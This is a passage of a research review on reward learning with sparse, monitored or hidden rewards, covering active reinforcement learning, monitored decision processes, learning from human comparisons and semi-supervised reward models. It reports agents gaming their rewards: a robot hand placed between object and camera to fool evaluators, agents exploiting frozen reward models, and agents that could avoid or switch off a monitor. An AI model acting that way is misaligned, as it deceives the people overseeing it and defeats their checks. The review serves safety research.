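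Because they cannot find the exact answer, Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. It keeps querying while the cost of that many queries is less than a constant α times its expected loss from committing to the arm that currently looks best. If the second-best arm has nine observations and trails by 0.2, their formula gives 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8 queries. With a query cost of c = 2, the total would be 16.

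In simulations of 10,000 rounds, they compared this heuristic with several other rules at query costs of c = 2 and c = 50. It never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the cost changed. Two of the other rules ignore the query cost, which explains some of their poor results. In a separate test with six arms, the heuristic did slightly better than stopping at a preset round, and its performance depended less on the choice of setting.

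Outside bandits, an agent's actions also determine which states it reaches, and it can use this to make fewer reward queries. It doesn't need to query the reward of a state it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so learning that position's reward can't improve anyone's play. The agent can also see where its actions lead without querying the reward, so it may do best to learn its way around first and query afterwards. This is the 2016 idea of learning a model from unlabelled episodes, but here the agent also uses the model to decide which labels to request.

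Krueger and colleagues tried two families of heuristics for such tasks. One simulates whole training runs to choose a number N, and then queries the first N visits to every state and action. The other estimates separately how much knowing each reward would improve the policy, and sets the number of queries to

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

where VOI is that estimated value of information per episode, E is the number of episodes left and k controls how readily the agent asks. With k = 1, 4,096 episodes left and c = 10, a reward worth 0.05 per episode would justify about 20 queries.

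Neither family did best in every environment. The separate estimates did better in a ten-step environment where most states were unavoidable, because the agent didn't waste queries on them. The simulation approach did better in a small grid and in a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end. In the chain, an agent that never queried did remarkably well when the query cost was high, probably because the task was so hard and the agent's initial guesses were so optimistic. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation.

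### A monitor between the agent and its reward

Krueger's agent gets an answer whenever it asks, but in a real house the owner may be out or a sensor may have failed. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases by separating the *environment*, which generates a reward for every action as usual, from the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees it.

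The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home or how much battery a sensor has left. At each step the agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action, and the monitor shows it either a reward value or nothing. The monitor can also generate its own reward, such as a penalty for using the sensor. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of environment and monitor rewards, including the environment rewards it never observes. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always request the environment reward, always receives it on request, and incurs a penalty of c for each request.

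In this literature, the monitor's output is called a "proxy reward", which is easy to confuse with the 2016 usage. The main theoretical results assume a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing.

The split matters when a robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody scores the spill, but it is as bad as if the owner had been watching. Parisi and colleagues argue that the robot shouldn't take the lack of feedback to mean that all behaviour is equally good, or learn to avoid criticism by damaging the sensors. The monitor's state doesn't affect the environment reward, so whatever the robot learned about spills under supervision still applies when nobody is watching.

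How an agent handles missing rewards can determine whether it learns to stop asking for them. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, a simulated robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 for each step on which it asks to see its reward. It does best if it asks while learning and then stops. An agent that predicted the missing rewards with a neural network did this. An agent that replaced them with zeros never stopped asking, because it valued watering a plant at 0.8 (1 − 0.2) when it asked and at zero when it didn't. A third agent, which discarded every step without a visible reward, kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

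### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Suppose nobody ever inspects the locked server room. The owner might want it mopped, or a wet mop might destroy the machines, and the robot will never learn which from experience. The Alberta group calls such a problem *unsolvable* because the agent cannot tell which policy is best.

When some rewards can never be observed, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* falls back on a *minimax-optimal* policy, which does as well as possible assuming that each of those rewards has its lowest possible value. The robot therefore stays out of the server room, even if going in would have pleased the owner.

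It is hard to tell a reward that is never visible from one that is only rarely visible. The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, builds on a standard method that adds a bonus to uncertain estimates so that the agent checks them. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A hidden reward is never observed, so its bonus would never shrink and the agent would return to the server room forever. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has not yet seen. But an agent with that assumption would never check a room that someone occasionally inspects, where the reward is sometimes visible.

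To get around this, the algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In *optimize* episodes the agent acts on the pessimistic estimates. In *observe* episodes it tries to see rewards that it hasn't seen before. After n failed attempts at a given step, it takes the chance of success on the next attempt to be at most

1 − exp(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, the limit is 63% after three failures, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300. The agent gradually loses interest, and in practice observe episodes become rarer as training goes on.

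The paper proves a limit on how long this takes, the first such result for monitored problems. With high probability, the policy's value is within ε of the minimax-optimal policy's on all but a certain number of timesteps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

|S| × |A| × H / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, including the monitor's, H is the maximum length of an episode, and γ is the discount factor. The new term is ρ, the smallest non-zero probability of observing an environment reward. If the monitor works only one time in 20, ρ is 0.05 and the limit is 20 times as high as for a monitor that always works. A lower bound for a simpler bandit problem shows that no algorithm could substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

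Because ρ covers only non-zero probabilities, a reward that is visible once in a million attempts makes the limit enormous, while one that is never visible doesn't affect ρ at all. When a reward is never visible, the agent instead aims at a policy that may be worse than the true best. The formula shows how the difficulty grows, but it is useless for forecasting training time, since a discount factor of 0.99 alone contributes a factor of ten billion.

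The main experiment uses a small grid with a treasure chest worth 1, some gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares whose rewards are never visible. The agent can press a button to switch on the monitor, but loses 0.2 per step while it is on. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, though learning took much longer. Agents that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. Directed-E², the previous best algorithm, from *Beyond Optimism*, kept walking onto the squares whose rewards are never visible. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

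The hidden squares in the grid were worth −10, so pessimism about them was bound to look good. If they had been harmless, the same caution could have made the agent miss a shortcut. Directed-E² also started with random guesses about the value of these squares. According to a footnote in the paper, pessimistic starting values would let it learn the right policy eventually.

### Guessing the unseen rewards

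An algorithm that keeps a separate count for every state can't learn anything about one room from another. The plant-watering task has more than 10^21 states, so the 2026 paper uses neural networks, which can generalise. In one test, the monitor covered only the left half of a room. By the definition above, this problem is unsolvable, because the agent has no way to rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The agent still watered plants in both halves, and its reward predictions were equally accurate in both. This is the reward regression of Finn and colleagues in a new setting, and it works here because the two halves look almost the same.

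Then the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half only. Watering a cactus lowers the reward by 1, but the agent never sees this penalty. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The rug in the cleaning example poses the same danger.

In a last test, they trained 500 reward models and optimized the policy against the most pessimistic model in each random sample of ten. The resulting agent watered one unfamiliar plant about four-fifths less and ordinary plants somewhat more. This caution also has a drawback, because some unfamiliar plants may need water and a cautious agent will leave them dry.

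### How the three compare with the 2016 proposal

| Feature of the 2016 proposal | S3G | Active reinforcement learning | Monitored decision processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable reward, rarely seen | Reliable, but unlimited in labelled environments | Yes, at a price | Yes, if the monitor is truthful |
| Learns from unlabelled experience | Yes, for both reward and policy | Yes, about where actions lead | Yes, and neural versions also predict rewards |
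| Chooses its labels | No | Yes | Often, though a request may fail |
| Learns which proxies to trust | No | No | No |
| Can tamper with a proxy | No | No | It can avoid or switch off the monitor, but not falsify a score |
| Success counts all episodes and the cost of labels | All conditions, but not the cost | Yes | Yes, if the monitor's reward includes the cost |

Active reinforcement learning comes closest to Christiano's accounting. It has no separate penalty for each episode, but an agent that learns slowly does badly in more of its fixed number of episodes. Monitored decision processes add an unreliable supervisor, and an agent could learn to avoid supervision.

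The row with three "no" entries matters most for safety, since Christiano's safety argument was about signals like the button presses. In all three lines of work, the agent sees either the true reward or no reward. It has no easily obtained but fallible signal to learn from, so these experiments can't show whether an agent would keep such a signal accurate.

These experiments are also all small or simulated. Finn and colleagues thought S3G could probably run on a physical robot, since it needs only hundreds of trials for some tasks, but they tested it only in a simulator. Krueger and colleagues used bandits and environments with a handful of states, and the Alberta experiments used grids and similar toy problems. The 2026 paper still lists trials in industrial automation and autonomous robotics as future work.

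## Learning from human comparisons, 2017–2018

Finn, Krueger and the Alberta group tested their agents on rewards that a program computed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human judgements instead. Two of the paper's six authors, Christiano and Amodei, had also written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Leike had worked with Krueger on active reinforcement learning.

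### The training loop

The agent never sees the true reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more *predicted* reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
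3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

People judge whole clips, but the reward model has to predict a reward for every timestep. Christiano and colleagues therefore add up the predicted rewards in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. An Atari clip has 25 timesteps, and the comparison doesn't show which of them decided the choice. But over many comparisons, moments that often appear in preferred clips end up with high predicted rewards.

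People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would carry a penalty of about 10, enough to distort the model. The researchers therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, so the model never gives any answer a probability below 5%, and the same mistake carries a penalty of about 3.

To choose the pairs, the program draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and scores them with an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It keeps the pairs on which the three predictions vary most. If the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, a person's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. In principle, this avoids spending the budget on questions people disagree about,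 such as whether papers belong in neat piles.

Disagreement does not measure whether the answer to a query would change what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information, as Krueger's group had tried to do for much smaller problems.

### Results on robots and games

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and seven Atari games. Contractors compared 700 pairs of clips for a typical robot task and 5,500 for a game. Each pair took them three to five seconds on average, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on the true reward and on *synthetic* labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

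With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward on all the robot tasks, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer an upright robot. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

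The games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never matched them. With human labels, the agent playing Qbert did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. The resulting agent beat one trained on the true reward, because the latter rarely overtook a car by chance.

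Christiano and colleagues say in the abstract of the conference version that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions, but in the longer version they say less than 1%. For Atari, the share works out to about half a percent, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million timesteps.

The researchers also tried goals for which no reward function existed. The best known is a backflip, which the one-legged robot learned from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), these took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Other agents learned to run on one leg and to keep level with other cars in Enduro. The researchers supplied these comparisons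 themselves, and the evidence of success is video, since there was no true reward to measure against.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. One variant picked clips at random instead of by disagreement. Compared with this variant, picking by disagreement had mixed results and made performance worse in some tasks. A year later, the team on a follow-up Atari project dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model. Later results were also mixed. Disagreement beat random choice on a simulated running robot in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), but not for a language model in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022).

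The rule may have failed because it estimates uncertainty from only three models. It may also favour odd clips that the agent will seldom produce again, whereas random clips reflect what the agent usually does. Neither explanation has direct support in these experiments.

Another variant, which collected all its comparisons at the start, gave a clearer result. Early clips show an agent that has barely learned anything, so the reward model learns only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model can overestimate rewards in situations on which it has had no feedback.

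The full method collects human comparisons throughout training. In Atari, it collects 500 at the start and then gradually slows down, reaching a tenth of the initial rate after 45 million timesteps. A fixed number of labels is more useful when some are saved for behaviour the agent hasn't learned yet. For the cleaning robot, this means keeping a few inspections for later in training, when it may learn to sweep dirt under the rug.

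### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

Comparisons help little when every clip is equally bad. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse as well as hidden from the agent, an untrained player almost never scores, so most pairs of clips end in a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by first having the agent imitate a few episodes by an expert player. The agent then went through the same loop of comparisons and reward modelling, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

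The demonstrations could also supply labels. In some runs, a program paired each clip in the first batch with a random clip from the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better. A batch of 500 human comparisons thus produced 1,000 more without further human labeling. These labels resemble pseudo-labels, except that a fixed rule assigns them instead of a model. They helped in the three games where exploration is hardest, but hurt performance in Breakout because the expert hadn't played well.

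About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The best-equipped agents outscored an agent that had the same demonstrations and saw the true reward at every step in only two games, Pong (19 points against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500). They scored lower in the other seven, sometimes far lower, as in Hero (35,000 against 106,000) and Seaquest (500 against 12,400).

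Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though they had a finished reward model from the first step. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, which is a clear case of overoptimisation.

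This failure is more worrying than the endless rallies in Pong because the frozen models were trained on up to 6,800 comparisons spread over a complete and successful training run, while the Pong reward model was trained only on beginners' play. The frozen models were accurate enough for the agent that had trained alongside them. A new agent played differently and found errors that the first had never reached, or that new labels had corrected in time. A reward model can therefore pass every check on one agent's behaviour and still be unsafe for another agent to optimise.

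Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in score but no persistent exploitation when labels arrived throughout training. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop is effective against exploitation in Atari games. But in most of their runs the labels came from a program that read the true score, and such a program correctly labels any exploit it is shown. Labels from real people gave clearly worse results in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong, they favoured hitting the ball over winning the point, so missing the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart gave it an easy hit.

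### How the experiments differ from the 2016 Atari proposal

Amodei and colleagues had wanted an agent to learn Atari games from a few direct rewards by discovering that the score on the screen predicts them. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, because an agent could otherwise read its reward off the screen. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, and withheld the signal that a game had ended. This was reasonable for testing whether people's comparisons can teach a task, but it left the agents with no proxy to discover and no displayed score to alter.

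The 2017 method is closest to the last variant in the 2016 list, in which the screen shows no score and the agent asks about a handful of well-chosen frames. However, the 2017 method used thousands of comparisons, and the agent didn't ask for them. A fixed schedule set the number of questions, and a separate program picked the clips from behaviour the agent had already produced. Labels didn't reduce the agent's reward, so it never had to decide whether a question was worth the penalty, as Krueger's agents did. It also never had to stop playing in order to ask.

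A direct comparison with the 2016 baseline is also missing. Ibarz and colleagues say a fair comparison for their method would be an agent that sees its true reward on only 1% of training steps, which is almost exactly the random-label setting of 2016. They say this agent would perform very poorly but report no results for it.

They did try another of the 2016 ideas, using unlabelled behaviour to improve the reward model itself. Every frame the agent sees is an unlabelled example, so they applied a leading semi-supervised technique, which trains a model to give consistent predictions on such examples. It saved few labels and made training less stable. They were unsure whether the technique is poorly suited to Atari images or to reward learning itself. In Pong, for instance, a difference of a few pixels can separate a successful return from a lost point.

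### What a comparison leaves out

In the 2016 proposal, a label was the true reward of an episode or a timestep, whereas a comparison shows only which of two options is better. As Ibarz and colleagues note, comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100, so the model can learn the difference only from other pairs that involve rewards in between. In Seaquest, comparisons did not convey how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies. Slightly inconsistent human labels give some information about the size of a difference, because people's choices vary more when the options are close, but labels from a program that always picks the higher score give none.

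Comparisons have advantages, though. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores, even when a program provided both without error, because the rewards varied so much in size that scores were hard to predict. In Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

The bigger change is that each label covers only a short clip, and the instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in it. A two-second clip of the cleaning robot dropping a phone into a bin looks much like one of it dropping a sweet wrapper, and the data would never include the owner searching for the phone the next morning.

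Labels also became much easier to obtain. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. One label therefore cost as much as roughly 14,400 timesteps, or 16 minutes of play. In his 2016 formula, Christiano had weighted one label as heavily as 1,000 whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that reducing the number of labels further would already bring diminishing returns.

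### A solution, or a narrower problem

This work arguably solved the problem posed in 2016. The agent gets information about the true reward for under 1% of its experience, learns from the rest through a reward model, and is evaluated on all of it. This combines the first two approaches on the 2016 list, supervised and active reward learning. Amodei and colleagues had hoped for agents that learn almost as well as if every episode had a label, and the agents controlling simulated robots did so. They had also named robot locomotion with human-supplied rewards as a natural follow-up experiment, and two of them had carried it out a year later.

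The 2017 method arguably addresses a narrower problem than the 2016 proposal, because its only human judgements are quick reactions. The 2016 proposal assumed a slow, reliable judgement and treated quick reactions only as evidence about it. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The evaluators preferred those clips, so training reinforced the trick. The researchers fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only because they had noticed the trick. The agent in Christiano's 2016 proposal would have had a reason to avoid it, since a careful inspection would sometimes follow and would count for more than the quick reaction.

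The second case seems to me a stronger reading of the safety argument, but not of the formal definition, which the method largely satisfies.

Even with fewer labels, the method also depends on each comparison being quick. If each of the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game needed a three-hour inspection, the labelling would take 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

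## Reward models trained on guessed labels

The reward models of 2017 and 2018 learned only from labelled comparisons, except in one unsuccessful attempt in Atari. Later methods guess the missing labels and train the reward model on the guesses as well, which is semi-supervised learning in the strict sense. Researchers tried this first on simulated robots and later on language models.

### Filling in zeros

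In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. The arm learned *offline*, meaning only from a fixed log of about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. The true reward was 1 at timesteps where the task was solved and 0 otherwise. A reward model was trained to predict this reward from camera images.

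The researchers compared two kinds of label. An episode-level label records that an episode succeeded, but not when, and they used 181 to 371 of these per task. A timestep-level label records the reward at every moment of an episode. Labeling this way takes the annotator much more work, and they used only 16 to 47 episodes with these labels per task.

Their simplest semi-supervised method trains on the timestep labels and assumes a reward of zero everywhere else. Some of these zeros are wrong because the unlabelled episodes include successes, but the resulting policies still performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Reward models trained without the unlabelled episodes sometimes produced worse policies than plain imitation of the demonstrations, and using eight times as many labels seldom closed the gap.

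Guessing zero works because it is usually right. Episodes end 20 timesteps after the task is solved, or after 400 timesteps if it never is. Suppose half of the unlabelled episodes succeed at step 180 and end at step 200, while the other half fail and end at step 400. Zero is then wrong for 20 of every 600 timesteps, or about 3%.

The wrong zeros also do less harm than one might expect. The training objective gives the labelled and unlabelled sets equal weight, so the best prediction for a type of image that shows success is

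p_L / (p_L + p_U)

where p_L is the share of such images in the labelled episodes and p_U is their share in the unlabelled ones. With shares of 10% and 3.3%, the prediction is 0.75 instead of 1. Images of failure still get 0, so the model ranks success above failure. The labelled episodes were all successes, so the unlabelled ones probably also helped by showing the model many ways to fail.

Guessing zero misleads the reward model when the unlabelled data contain a kind of success that no labelled episode shows. Then p_L is zero, so the prediction is also zero, as in the example of the owner who inspects only the meeting rooms. Zero is also a poor guess when most behaviour deserves some credit, as in the example of the evenings worth 3, 8 and 5.

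Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use semi-supervised learning to address sparse rewards rather than missing ones. Their agent sees its reward at every step, but they treat the steps with zero reward as unlabelled and assign some of them a positive reward.

For episode-level labels, Konyushkova and colleagues guessed that the reward in a successful episode is 0 up to some fixed time and 1 afterwards. They then split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used each model to relabel the other half. Repeating this refined the guesses without letting a model memorise its own guesses. With 200 to 300 demonstrations, the method matched the one that used timestep labels.

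Two details make the saving in labels less impressive. To choose among candidate reward models, Konyushkova and colleagues annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task, more than they had used for training with timestep labels. Their success also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm, which tolerates errors in the reward because it mostly imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. A second algorithm reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but learned almost nothing useful from a learned reward.

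### Pseudo-labels for robot comparisons

In the 2020 work, a fixed rule supplied the first guesses. SURF, a 2022 method, takes them from the reward model itself. It builds on PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed to reduce the number of comparisons a robot needs.

PEBBLE adds two steps to the 2017 training loop. Before anyone labels any clips, the robot practises with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Then, whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the predicted reward for all the robot's past behaviour so that the policy can keep learning from old experience.

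PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 comparisons labelled by a program. The researchers also labelled comparisons themselves, and used 50 to teach a one-legged robot a backflip, where the 2017 team had used about 900. A two-legged robot trained on a handwritten reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to use both legs with 200 human comparisons.

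PEBBLE uses unlabelled behaviour to train the policy, but its reward model learns only from real labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses unlabelled behaviour to train the reward model too. Each time the program labels some pairs of clips, SURF draws 10 or 100 times as many unlabelled pairs from the robot's past behaviour. The reward model predicts a winner for each pair, and SURF keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label only if its probability exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 in some tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability p requires a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so these thresholds correspond to gaps of about 4.6 and 6.9.

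SURF also crops the clips. It cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 timesteps from each 60-timestep clip in a pair and keeps the original label, assuming that the preference would be the same for slightly shorter clips. Both stretches have the same length because the model adds up rewards over time, so a longer stretch could get a higher total just from its length.

On a task where the robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labels to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels on all six manipulation tasks, and matched training on the true reward on four. On a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made results worse.

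These results are much better than those of the Atari team, whose semi-supervised technique saved few labels in 2018. SURF also helped when the robot learned from images, so images alone probably don't explain the poor Atari results. But every label in SURF's experiments came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so Park and colleagues did not test what happens when the real labels contain a bias that carries over into the pseudo-labels.

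### Self-training on language-model answers

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the same idea to reward models for chatbots. Their method, SSRM, repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons.
2. Use it to pick the better answer in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs where its confidence is at least 0.8.
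4. Train a new reward model on the real labels and the kept pseudo-labels, then return to step 2.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one question at 4.0 and 1.0. The gap is 3.0, so the model's confidence in the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−3.0)), or about 0.95. For another question the scores are 2.2 and 2.0, and the gap of 0.2 gives a confidence of about 0.55. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, so SSRM would keep the first pair and drop the second. (The larger models in the experiments read both answers together and output a probability directly, but the filter works the same way.)

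If these confidences are accurate, 1,000 pairs like the first produce about 50 wrong labels, while 1,000 like the second produce about 450. Without the filter, doubtful pairs would also have more influence on training. The gradient that widens the score gap is 1 minus the model's confidence in the label, which is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second.

He and colleagues took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories. The table gives the average accuracy across the categories after three rounds of self-training.

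| Reward model | Real labels used | Trained on those labels only | With pseudo-labels | Trained on all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | No new ones | 58.0% | 70.1% | Not tested |

PairRM, a small model of 0.4 billion parameters, was already a reward model, so it started directly with pseudo-labels, on a separate dataset.

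For Llama3-8B, self-training closed nearly 90% of the performance gap between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. But the same model reached 83.7% with a quarter of the labels and no pseudo-labels, and adding the other three quarters raised that by only 2.5 points. It is therefore fairer to say that self-training replaced about 131,000 real labels than 656,000. At Lambert's minimum of a dollar each, 131,000 labels would cost about $131,000. He et al. started with a sixteenth because a quarter left little room for improvement.

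Most of these results measure the reward model, not a policy trained with it. In the one policy test, the researchers labelled the same data with two Gemma reward models and trained a chatbot on each set of labels. On a standard test, the chatbot scored 1.41 out of 10 before this training, 1.76 with labels from the reward model trained only on real labels, and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one. All three scores are very low.

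### Grading single answers

SSRM still needs answers in pairs. Many existing datasets contain only one answer per question, because people collected them to show a model what good answers look like. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SSPO, which guesses whether each single answer is good or bad.

SSPO computes rewards from the language model itself instead of using a separate reward model. An answer's reward is the average log-probability per token that the model gives it, multiplied by a constant. Training on labelled pairs raises the reward of winning answers and lowers that of losing ones. SSPO estimates how the rewards of winners and losers are distributed, then picks the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers. An unpaired answer above the threshold becomes a pseudo-winner, and one below it becomes a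 pseudo-loser. For example, if both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the winners' average is 2 higher, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, and about 16% of each group falls on the wrong side.

A single threshold works only if rewards are comparable across questions, but comparisons determine only the difference in reward between two answers to the same question. A fluent answer to an easy question may therefore count as good mainly because its words are easy to predict.

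Lee and colleagues prove that if the labelled winners and losers are far enough apart, some threshold will, with high probability, separate every winner from every loser. For 611 comparisons and a probability of 95%, their condition requires the two groups' averages to be about nine standard deviations apart, but their plots show the groups overlapping heavily early in training. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and in practice the method relies on the estimated threshold being good enough.

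To limit early mistakes, SSPO starts with all the weight on real labels and gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labels. In the main experiment, with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, the weight on real labels can fall to about 3%.

The researchers measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each chatbot's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The closest comparison is SimPO, a method with the same reward that learns only from labelled pairs:

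| Language model | Labelled pairs | SimPO, labelled pairs only | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 611 | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6,113 | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 611 | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 6,113 | 13.0% | 20.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO did better with 611 pairs than any rival method did with ten times as many. With Llama3 and 611 pairs, SSPO gained almost nothing, and SSRM scored slightly higher, at 14.9%.

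It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from correct guesses. SSPO trains on 20,786 answers that SimPO does not use. In one example, the chatbot learned to explain how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much like a detailed answer in the unpaired data. Extra training on well-written answers might have taught it this style without any pseudo-labels. A control that marked every unpaired answer as good would help separate the effect of the guesses from that of the extra training, but the main comparison does not include one.

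A toy experiment on label noise is similarly hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs, so the labels carried no information on average. With 10 pairs, SSPO still reached 76% accuracy, which cannot have come from the labels. With 100 pairs it reached only 56%.

### Confident mistakes

A confidence filter can't catch confident mistakes, and a bias in the reward model produces exactly those.

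Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its quality to one point for every 100 words. Answer A is one point better in quality than answer B, but B is 400 words longer. The model therefore scores B 3 points higher, which gives a confidence of 0.95 that B is better. The pair passes the 0.8 threshold with the wrong label, and training on it in the next round raises the weight on length and lowers the weight on quality.

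If B were only 100 words longer, length and quality would cancel out, and the filter would drop the pair. So the filter keeps pairs where length decides the outcome and drops those where quality could offset it. The next reward model trains on many examples in which the longer answer won, and it gives length more weight. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. If long, poor answers are rare, a model may be right on 95% of the pairs where it is 95% confident and still be wrong about nearly all the long, poor answers. He and colleagues found that self-training made Gemma's confidence more accurate overall, but an overall measure would not detect this kind of error. They acknowledge that a weak initial model can spread its errors through later rounds, but consider the threshold a substantial protection.

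Their own results contain some signs of a length bias. In RewardBench, the better answers tend to be longer in the "Chat" category and simpler in the "Chat Hard" category. The clearest case of harm is PairRM, which received no new real labels. It improved slightly on Chat, from 90% to 92%, but fell from 53% to 43% on Chat Hard. Gemma scored 36% on Chat Hard both before and after self-training, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. But it reached only 37.5% with all the real labels, so its low score is due at least partly to the data or the size of the model. Llama3-8B improved on Chat Hard from 41% to 59%, so self-training can evidently correct a bias as well as preserve one.

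Real labels are the obvious remedy, but pseudo-labels may far outnumber them. In the last round for Llama3-8B, there were about seven pseudo-labels for every real one.

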